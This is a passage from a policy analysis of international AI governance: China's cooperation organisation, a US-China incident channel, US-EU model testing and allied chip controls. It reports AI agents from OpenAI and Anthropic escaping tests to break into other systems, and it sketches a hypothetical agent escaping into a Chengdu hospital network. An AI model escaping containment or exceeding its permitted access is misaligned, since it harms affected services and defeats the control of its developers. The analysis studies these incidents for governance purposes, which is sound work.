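Xi Jinping presents the organisation as a way to help developing countries, most of which cannot build advanced models themselves. In Shanghai he promised 5,000 training places over five years and regional centres with African and Southeast Asian countries. Together with China's cheap open-weight models, these promises offer countries such as Kenya and Laos help that the AI summits did not provide.

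Critics see the organisation as a plan to spread Chinese technology and rules. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any arms control for AI, argue that it would let Beijing pose as the architect of AI governance, speed up the transfer of technology to China and its allies, and delay the leading country. They wrote shortly before the signing and disclose that an AI model drafted most of that part of their article.

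Their last point is hard to accept, because the organisation can neither delay American developers nor give China access to American technology. The United States is not a member and has no duty to follow its decisions. The risk to its members is more serious. A country that builds its public services on Chinese models, cloud systems and standards would find switching expensive, and Beijing could use that dependence as leverage. India's World quotes Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, who describes Chinese openness as "openness to the diffusion of Chinese capabilities".

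The same could be said of American technology: foreign users lost access to Fable 5 in June. So the organisation can serve both development and Chinese influence, and many members are choosing between dependence on Chinese technology and dependence on American technology. The development purpose would be more credible if the training covered models from several countries and if members could adopt a standard over China's objection.

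### Consensus and legitimacy

Critics often object that agreements open to every state end up weak. Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to reduce texts to the least that all states will accept, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, a UN text adopted in 2024, drew this criticism.

Simple arithmetic shows why numbers might matter. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each state:

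| States that must agree | Chance that none objects |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 128 | 28% |
| 193 | 14% |

In practice, states follow their allies and blocs when they object, and diplomats in Geneva could have named the likely objectors before the talks began. Smaller groups have produced weak texts too. The 35 states that signed the military pledge took on no legal duty, and the Council of Europe's 46 members and their partners left defence and most research out of their convention. The number of states seems to matter less than whether the text restricts the United States, China or Russia, and whether those governments must agree to it.

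The main argument for wide membership is legitimacy. At the conference in Shanghai, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. People in countries without advanced AI companies will live with the consequences of AI, so their governments have a reasonable claim to a say. Altman similarly told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

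Legitimacy also has a practical use, because an agreement that restricted chips or large training runs would need help from countries that host data centres or that smugglers could move chips through. The American chip rule of November covers Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, all of which joined the Shanghai organisation. If the United States later asks them to enforce limits that it agreed with a few partners, they may well object that they had no part in the decision. The United States could use chip licences to secure their cooperation, but a government that helps only under pressure has little reason to look hard for violations.

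A smaller group of states can draft an agreement that is open to all. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, bans a whole class of weapons and lets inspectors into private chemical plants. A UN-linked conference of about 40 states wrote it by consensus, and any state could then sign. By the time the talks finished in 1992, the United States and the Soviet Union had largely decided that they could do without chemical weapons, and had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their own. Neither the United States nor China has decided that it can do without advanced AI.

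## The United States and China: an incident channel and a dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries' companies lead in AI, but the agreement does not limit what those companies may build. By late November neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work.

### Talks before September 2026

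President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. They issued no joint statement, and they did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. But when Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding and gave neither government a way to verify the other's compliance. Both governments probably gave up little by making it, because there was no public sign that either planned to leave that decision to a machine.

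Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The summit seems to have helped the AI talks mostly indirectly, by keeping the two governments in regular contact over trade.

On 20 September, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer in New York. They discussed AI as well as trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

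Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks. With trade officials in charge, either government can more easily exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but a quarrel over tariffs could also halt the AI talks.

### Two official accounts of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote that he expected AI to feature prominently in the talks. He favoured leaving it "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control.

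The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese government's list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
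| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two accounts differ mainly in terminology. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China's own list uses only "AI".

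Both governments evidently mean the AI that companies build now, not superintelligence. But the officials who write the channel's rules will need a definition that works whatever their leaders call the technology.

Neither account defines an incident. The term could cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, a stolen model and an agent that attacks a power station, or only the last of these. The accounts also don't specify whether companies must report to their governments, how soon a government must pass on a warning, or what the warning must contain. On 17 November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

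The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It is unclear whether officers would use the military crisis line or the new AI channel if an AI-controlled military drone crossed a border by mistake.

Trump could agree to the dialogue and the channel without the Senate, which is one reason the two governments could move quickly.

### What the November meetings produced

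Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents.

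Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Neither topic appeared in the September accounts. Exchanging practices is a much smaller step than accepting each other's test results, but it would give technical staff a reason to meet. He added that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

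Whether the promised November exchange took place is unclear. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue. It says that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of AI officials that month. If the leaders' meeting was the exchange, they had about an hour to cover AI as well as trade, Taiwan and Iran.

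The American announcements came after Trump and Bessent had flown home. On 20 November Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

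An army that let a drone choose its own targets after a general had ordered the attack would comply with the second version but probably not with the first. Both go beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a satellite that can photograph a missile cannot show whether a person or a program chose the target.

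Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or give a date, and that growing technology outages in the United States had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The guardrails are only a stated intention until the two governments publish a text.

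### An AI agent in a hospital network

To see what the channel would need, suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack, on a network the company believes is cut off from the internet. Someone has left a connection open, and the agent gets out, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. It enters the records system of a hospital in Chengdu. Doctors there cannot open patients' files, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

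Chinese investigators can see that the attack is coming from American computers, but they can't easily tell whether a criminal, a spy agency or a failed test is behind it. Washington could warn them that it was an accident and help the hospital stop it. Without such a warning, the Chinese government might treat the break-in as sabotage and retaliate.

For that warning to arrive in time, several people have to act within hours:

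| Step | Who acts | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the agent has escaped | The developer | Records of what the agent does, and staff who watch them |
| Tell the US government | The developer | A legal duty to report, a deadline and a threshold |
| Warn China | A US government office | Authority to send a warning without waiting for the president |
| Reach the hospital | A Chinese government office | Staff on duty at all hours, with contacts at hospitals |
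| End the break-in | The developer and the hospital | Power to order a shutdown, and permission to share technical details |

The developer's report is the weakest step. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, so a break-in that only locked the hospital's files might not qualify. The law also has no provision for warning another country.

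Since November 2025, China has had strict rules on reporting cyber incidents, with deadlines as short as one hour for operators of critical systems. If the hospital counted as such an operator, Beijing would learn of the attack quickly. But the rules mainly cover organisations whose own networks are affected, and they do not clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its agent has damaged a network abroad.

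Without a duty to report incidents, a developer has good reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and sanctions. The US government could ask for voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's promise, after the Fable 5 order, to warn about misuse faster. Requiring every developer to report would probably take an act of Congress. The Chinese government could require it by regulation, though companies and local officials there may also want to hide an embarrassing failure.

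The channel should cover incidents in which nobody dies, because most warnings would otherwise come too late to help. But if it covered every unauthorised connection, the offices would soon stop reading the alerts. If 20 developers each ran 1,000 tests a day and one test in 10,000 connected to an outside system, there would be two alerts a day, or about 730 a year. Limiting the rule to hospitals, power, water, banks and military networks would reduce that to about seven a year, if one in a hundred of those connections reached any of them.

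Each government would then have to choose an office to receive the reports and send the warnings. In Washington the Treasury leads the talks, but the Commerce Department tests AI models and the Department of Homeland Security handles attacks on civilian networks. In Beijing the work could fall to the commerce ministry, the internet regulator or the police. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile launches, and in 1987 each agreed to run a permanently staffed centre to exchange notices.

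The office that receives calls on an incident channel also needs its leaders' permission to answer. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry refused the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Either government could likewise refuse to answer calls on an AI channel during a crisis that the channel was meant to calm.

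A short warning could be useful if it told the hospital when the break-in began, which addresses the agent used, what accounts it created and whether it is still running. The developer would not have to reveal the model's weights or how it trained the model. The US government might still hesitate to describe the flaw that let the agent in, since American hospitals may use the same software.

China would also have to believe the message, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same apology. The warning would be more convincing if it came before China complained and if the attack stopped at the time the message gave. No government is likely to report its own spying, so the channel can help only with accidents and with crimes that a government wants to stop.

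The channel would have another gap if the countries were reversed. Suppose the agent, running on a Chinese open-weight model, breaks into a hospital in Ohio. The attacker would be running the model independently, so the Chinese developer would have no records of the attack and no way to stop it, and Beijing would have no warning to give. Bessent said in November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models. A channel in which each government reports on its own country's developers would miss many of those attacks, unless it also let the victim's government ask for help.

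Neither country has public rules for such a case, so the warning would currently depend on the developer choosing to call someone in government, and on that person knowing whom to call in Beijing.

### How far the relationship could go

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks an arrangement of this kind is close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. The two governments' stated aims give his view considerable support.

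Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." An accident warning fits the aim of keeping that lead because it gives away very little, whereas joint research or a shared limit on development would conflict with it.

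China's government objects to that lead. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said a fair relationship means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid Chinese supplement in the Los Angeles Times. China would probably want looser chip controls in return for any serious limit on its own AI. The US government tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

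Trump may also have less room to deliver on promises now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress, according to Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That matters little for a channel he can run without Congress, but it could matter for a law requiring companies to report.

People who expect more from the talks can point to their progress over two months. In September the governments agreed to exchange views and set up a channel. By 20 November US officials were also talking about testing methods, human involvement in military decisions and joint guardrails. Most of this may still be only talk, but it is a change from September, when Trump publicly rejected much of it.

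A working channel could also make a stricter agreement easier to reach. To run one, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, name offices to handle reports, and each learn whether the other's reports are accurate. A later agreement on testing would need all of this. If one government promptly warned the other about an embarrassing accident, it would also earn some trust.

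The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and that fear probably led to the hotline and did more than the hotline to bring about the ban.

The closer precedent is less encouraging. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and they set up talks between ministers and a hotline on cybercrime. The talks gradually stopped after Obama left office, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

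The aims that both governments have stated suggest which additions are realistic:

| Possible step | Against American aims | Against Chinese aims | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about accidents | Prevents misunderstandings and reveals little | Helps keep AI under human control | Good, once each side names an office |
| Comparing ways to test models | Useful, but could reveal what American models can do | Useful, since China could learn from the leader | Fair, if talks stay general |
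| A written rule on human control of military AI | Bessent says that competition does not affect it | Matches Xi's words, though China has not confirmed an agreement | Fair as a declaration, poor with inspections |
| Limits on training | Conflicts with keeping the lead | Acceptable only if they did not lock in the American lead | Poor unless aims change |

McGuire's view is therefore more convincing as a claim about what kinds of commitment are possible than about how many. The two governments could add several measures that slow neither of them down, and they seem to be doing so. Neither has said anything to suggest that exchanging warnings would lead it to accept a slower pace. A serious accident might lead them to accept one if it convinced both leaderships that they could lose control of their own systems.

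Each government takes part in the arrangement because it wants to hear about accidents in the other country and because the talks help keep the wider relationship calm. Leverage plays little part. Neither government has promised the other chips, minerals or access to models in return for honest warnings, or threatened a penalty for silence.

That second reason makes the dialogue depend on trade. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could use that meeting to name the two offices that will run the channel. This would require no new law and no concession on chips.

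## An agreement between the United States and the European Union

The EU negotiates as a single party, so an agreement with the United States would have only two parties but would cover 28 countries. The two sides have tried to cooperate on AI before, with modest results, so this may be a harder place to start than it looks. In its favor, most leading AI developers are American, and the EU already has a law that regulates them.

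### The Trade and Technology Council

The United States and the EU announced the Trade and Technology Council at a summit in June 2021. It was a forum for ministers and officials and had no powers of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) reports ten working groups and six meetings of ministers, the last in April 2024.

In December 2022 the council published a plan for measuring AI risks, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). Sixteen months later, officials had made clear progress only on the definitions:

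| Planned in December 2022 | Position in April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Shared definitions of key terms | 65 terms published in 2023; a second edition added 13 and changed 24 |
| A public collection of ways to measure AI risks | No mention in the ministers' last statement |
| A tracker of AI risks and incidents | No mention in the ministers' last statement |
| Tests that both sides could use | A promise of talks between the two sides' new AI offices |

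The figures for the definitions come from Digital Policy Alert's *US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement* and Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024). The White House published the ministers' last statement as *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024).

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council made progress on definitions partly by leaving any term that legislators were still debating out of the first edition of its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. At a public event in 2023, officials said that each side would keep "full autonomy" and that the council would not produce standards, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023).

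Even this worried some consumer advocates. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warns that officials could pre-empt legislators, for example by agreeing on a definition of "bias" that left out some kinds of discrimination.

The joint work on testing hardly began. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the main topics when the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute opened their talks in Washington were labelling AI-generated content, government computing power and socially useful AI. Testing for dangerous capabilities was not among them. Both sides joined an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, and NIST lists testing foundation models among the network's first topics. But the network had ten members and did not depend on the council.

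No one formally abolished the council. PISM's *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute, predicted that the Trump administration would ignore the council's meetings, and that seems to have happened. Congress had no formal role in approving the council's results, and the Congressional Research Service had asked whether results never written into US law would last.

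### The 2025 trade statement

Trade replaced regulation as the main subject of US-EU talks. On 21 August 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in which the United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres.

The EU cannot order companies to buy chips, so the planned chip purchases were more of a forecast than a promise, and an ambitious one. Brookings reports that in July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. That total, about $35 billion, has to cover more than chips. Other European buyers, such as cloud companies, would have to buy the rest.

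A second clause may matter more for an AI agreement. The EU planned to adopt security requirements like the American ones, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would try to make chip exports to Europe easier once those requirements were in place. European governments had reason to want easier access, because a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have given only ten of the 27 EU countries nearly unrestricted access to American chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

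The clause exchanges access for security, a kind of bargain that could also sustain an AI agreement. But it contains only a promise to try, and it does not cover AI models, so Europeans had no special protection when the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of technology policy at the Commission, raised the matter with the Trump administration in Washington that month, according to Omni's *Efter AI-stoppet*. The US government soon lifted the order, but neither side has announced a guarantee of future access.

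Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, although France had at first opposed joining. When the United States tried to widen the initiative in November, EU governments objected that definitions were vague and that the change could limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

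### The dispute over EU digital law

Most American complaints about EU digital law concern social media, competition and taxes. Four days after the 2025 trade statement, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the EU could get relief from steel and aluminium tariffs if it softened its digital rules. In December the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in response to those rules, including the AI developer Mistral.

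The US government has also objected to the EU's rules on AI. In spring 2025 the US mission to the EU urged the Commission not to adopt a draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code that July anyway. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused. At a conference in Munich in February 2026, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, named AI as a field for transatlantic cooperation but warned against a "fear of technology", as the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026) reports.

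The EU did delay part of the AI Act in 2026. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed more time for "high-risk" uses, such as systems that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that simpler rules would cut costs. Legislators' talks broke down at one point over whether products such as medical devices, which already have their own safety laws, should stay under the Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Update*. They later reached a deal, which took effect in July 2026:

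| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | No change |

Chatham House may well be right that fear of an American backlash, pressure from industry and worries about growth all contributed to the EU's shift away from safety. But the EU gave up little that would matter in an agreement on advanced AI. Developers of the most capable models still have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

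The Commission has also continued to fine American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a separate law on competition in digital markets, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### What the Commission has asked American developers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In one set, it asked some of the leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

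The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions in the autumn, because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a second round of questions in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

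Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the agents' escape, because it applies only to models already on the market and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply to tests as such, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a company challenges that reading and wins, the Commission will have little power over what happens before a model is released.

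The requests still give the EU some influence over American developers. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission about the first incidents before they became public. The Commission's new powers had not yet begun. But the Commission depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European organisations and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims itself.

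### What each side wants and could offer

The EU wants reliable access to American chips and models, and the ability to examine those models. In May 2026 it could not be confident of either. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not provided access to Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Only the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. By September the Commission was preparing its own secure facilities for tests.

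The US government wants Europe to impose fewer rules and fines on American companies, and it wants European customers for American chips. It also wants help keeping advanced technology, especially ASML's chipmaking machines, away from China.

Some of these aims are compatible. The EU could promise American developers that they won't have to repeat tests and that its officials will review results quickly. The United States could promise to warn the EU before it cuts off access to a model, and to let hospitals and other essential services keep using it while the two sides talk. Neither promise would be expensive or require the EU to rewrite the AI Act.

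The harder disagreements concern dependence and regulation. The US government offers access partly to keep Europeans as customers, but many European politicians want it only until they can build alternatives. Tech Policy Press' *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech or Trust* explains that Trump's attempt to take control of Greenland strengthened their wish to rely less on the United States. As the EU becomes less dependent, the US government has less reason to offer it guarantees.

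The EU also wants binding rules that apply worldwide. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen argues good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs, and that she has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. The Trump administration treats such rules as a threat to the American lead. Trump rejected them again in November, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

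### Accepting each other's model tests

The most promising narrow deal would let each side rely on the other's tests of AI models while keeping its own rules. American and European regulators can already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories under a 1998 agreement. AEI's *The Trade and Technology Council RIP* suggested that the council could broker more such agreements. In the 2025 trade statement, the two sides said they intended to accept each other's car standards.

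Suppose an American company finishes a new model, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the renamed US AI Safety Institute) tests it before release. In three of ten attempts, the model breaks into a simulated company network. The centre sends the results to the European AI Office, which checks that Europeans will get the same version and then tests only for risks the Americans left out. These could include harmful manipulation and threats to basic rights, which the AI Act covers but an American agency concerned with national security might not look for.

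Both governments would accept that result, but the Commission might still ask for stronger safeguards while the US government was content with the release.

The steps become harder as the commitment grows:

| Step | What the EU would need | What the United States would need |
|---|---|---|
| Test the same model and compare methods | A working arrangement by the Commission | A working arrangement by the Commerce Department |
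| Share confidential results | A confidentiality arrangement | Developers' consent, and clearance for any secret material |
| Let American tests count under EU rules | Commission guidance or a change to the code of practice | Nothing new |
| Promise in law to accept each other's results | Approval by the Council and Parliament | Probably an executive agreement |
| Make every leading developer submit to government tests | Probably a change to the AI Act | Probably an act of Congress |

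Even an informal arrangement may take the EU some time. The Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows that the Commission sent the Trade and Technology Council's non-binding AI roadmap to the member states for endorsement in 2022.

Sharing results also raises a legal question. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" once it has a suitable arrangement with them. The American centre tests models but does not regulate anyone, so lawyers might disagree about whether it qualifies. The two sides could avoid the problem if developers agreed to send the same test report to both.

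A bigger difficulty is that federal law does not require developers to have their models tested before release. In July 2026 the US government was still negotiating voluntary standards with them, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). An American company would save time if Europe accepted its American tests, but a European company has no mandatory federal test to skip. The United States would therefore have to offer something else in return, such as early test results, which would be valuable to the Commission because its own powers over a model are doubtful until the model's release.

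Regulators would take longer to trust each other's AI tests than to complete the paperwork for an agreement. The United States and the EU signed their agreement on medicines in 1998, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not accept the inspectors of every EU country until 2019. Trust can also weaken quickly. European regulators had long relied on American checks of Boeing aircraft, but after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, they carried out their own review before letting the plane fly again. The EU should keep the right to repeat any AI test, especially because the US government openly wants American developers to win.

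### Whether this is the place to start

The case for starting with the United States and the EU is that the United States has most of the leading developers, while the EU has a large market and the power to demand information from companies that sell there. Each has an office that examines advanced models, and many of the companies already deal with both. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) finds that much still unites the two sides despite their quarrels over digital policy.

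China's absence is a serious objection to any agreement that slows developers down, because Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. Its absence matters much less for an agreement on tests, because the AI Act also applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU. A test that American and European officials designed together could therefore be used on Chinese models too. A Chinese company could avoid the test by staying out of the European market, though people there might still download its open-weight models.

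Critics also point out that the EU has few leading AI developers. Chatham House notes that critics accuse European policymakers of regulating without "skin in the game", and that few other countries have copied the EU's approach to AI. If an agreement required both sides to limit AI development, the EU would have little to limit. But it can still require American companies to answer questions that their own government only asks them to answer voluntarily.

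The American objection to binding rules is harder to overcome. A US government that does not require tests at home is very unlikely to promise another government that it will require them. The EU hopes that the midterm elections have changed this. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees working with Congress as a chance to discuss global AI governance, though she expects it to take time.

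Congress cannot negotiate with the EU on the president's behalf, but it could require developers to let the government test their most capable models. American officials would then always have results to share, and a reason to accept European tests. Trump could veto such a law until January 2029. The two testing offices could start without waiting for a law, by testing a model already on sale in both markets and comparing their results.

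## A pact among the United States and its allies

The United States could extend such an arrangement to Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and its other partners. The group would include most leading AI developers and nearly all the companies that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them. It would leave out China. A government might want such a pact to stay ahead of China, to make AI development safer, or both.

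### What a lead is good for

A lead can help with safety by giving companies time to test their models. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and thorough testing would delay their next model by three months. They could do the tests and still be nine months ahead. If they were only two months ahead, the same tests would put them a month behind.

But a company that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company. It has little reason to accept a delay unless its domestic rival does too, so developers will probably not use their lead over China for safety unless governments impose common rules at home.

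Some measures serve both aims. Good security stops rival governments from stealing a model and criminals from getting a copy and removing the safeguards. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to track exported advanced chips. Its sponsors want to keep chips out of China, but inspectors might one day use similar trackers to check compliance with a limit on training.

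The aims of winning and preventing accidents conflict. A group that wants to win will keep its test results secret, even though sharing at least some of them, including with Beijing, could help prevent accidents. Any worldwide limit also needs China's agreement, and Chinese leaders may see little point in negotiating with a group that exists to keep them behind unless it offers to relax its controls.

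### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the equipment controls

The closest thing to a working pact covers chipmaking machines. When the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022, American manufacturers lost orders that the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still fill. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, after heavy American lobbying. But ASML could still sell deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind that can also produce fairly advanced chips.

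Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 and never published a text. Each ally then changed its own export rules:

| In force | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's best DUV machines |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adds two older DUV models |
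| April 2025 | The Netherlands adds some measuring and inspection equipment |

Neither government named China as the target. Both also avoided a treaty, so either could loosen its rules without breaking a legal commitment to the United States.

American pressure worked partly through US export rules that cover some foreign equipment. In October 2023 the United States used these rules to restrict two ASML models that the Dutch rules left out. The following year the Dutch government restricted the models itself and regained the power to decide individual cases. ASML now applies to the Dutch government for those licences. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* likewise describes the later Dutch changes as a way to keep control over the country's own companies.

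The Netherlands and Japan have resisted a ban on servicing chipmaking equipment in China. American toolmakers may not maintain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

Chinese companies used the gaps to stock up on chipmaking equipment. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and by one estimate their factories now have at least 340 DUV machines. The controls have still made China's AI chips expensive. Industry insiders estimate about 40% of the chips on each wafer work when Chinese factories use DUV machines for advanced designs, compared with the usual 80%.

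### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would force the allies to close those gaps. The Senate version gives the US government 150 days to negotiate matching controls, which could be extended by 90 days. If the talks fail, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment itself. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would automatically cover the factories of five named Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker.

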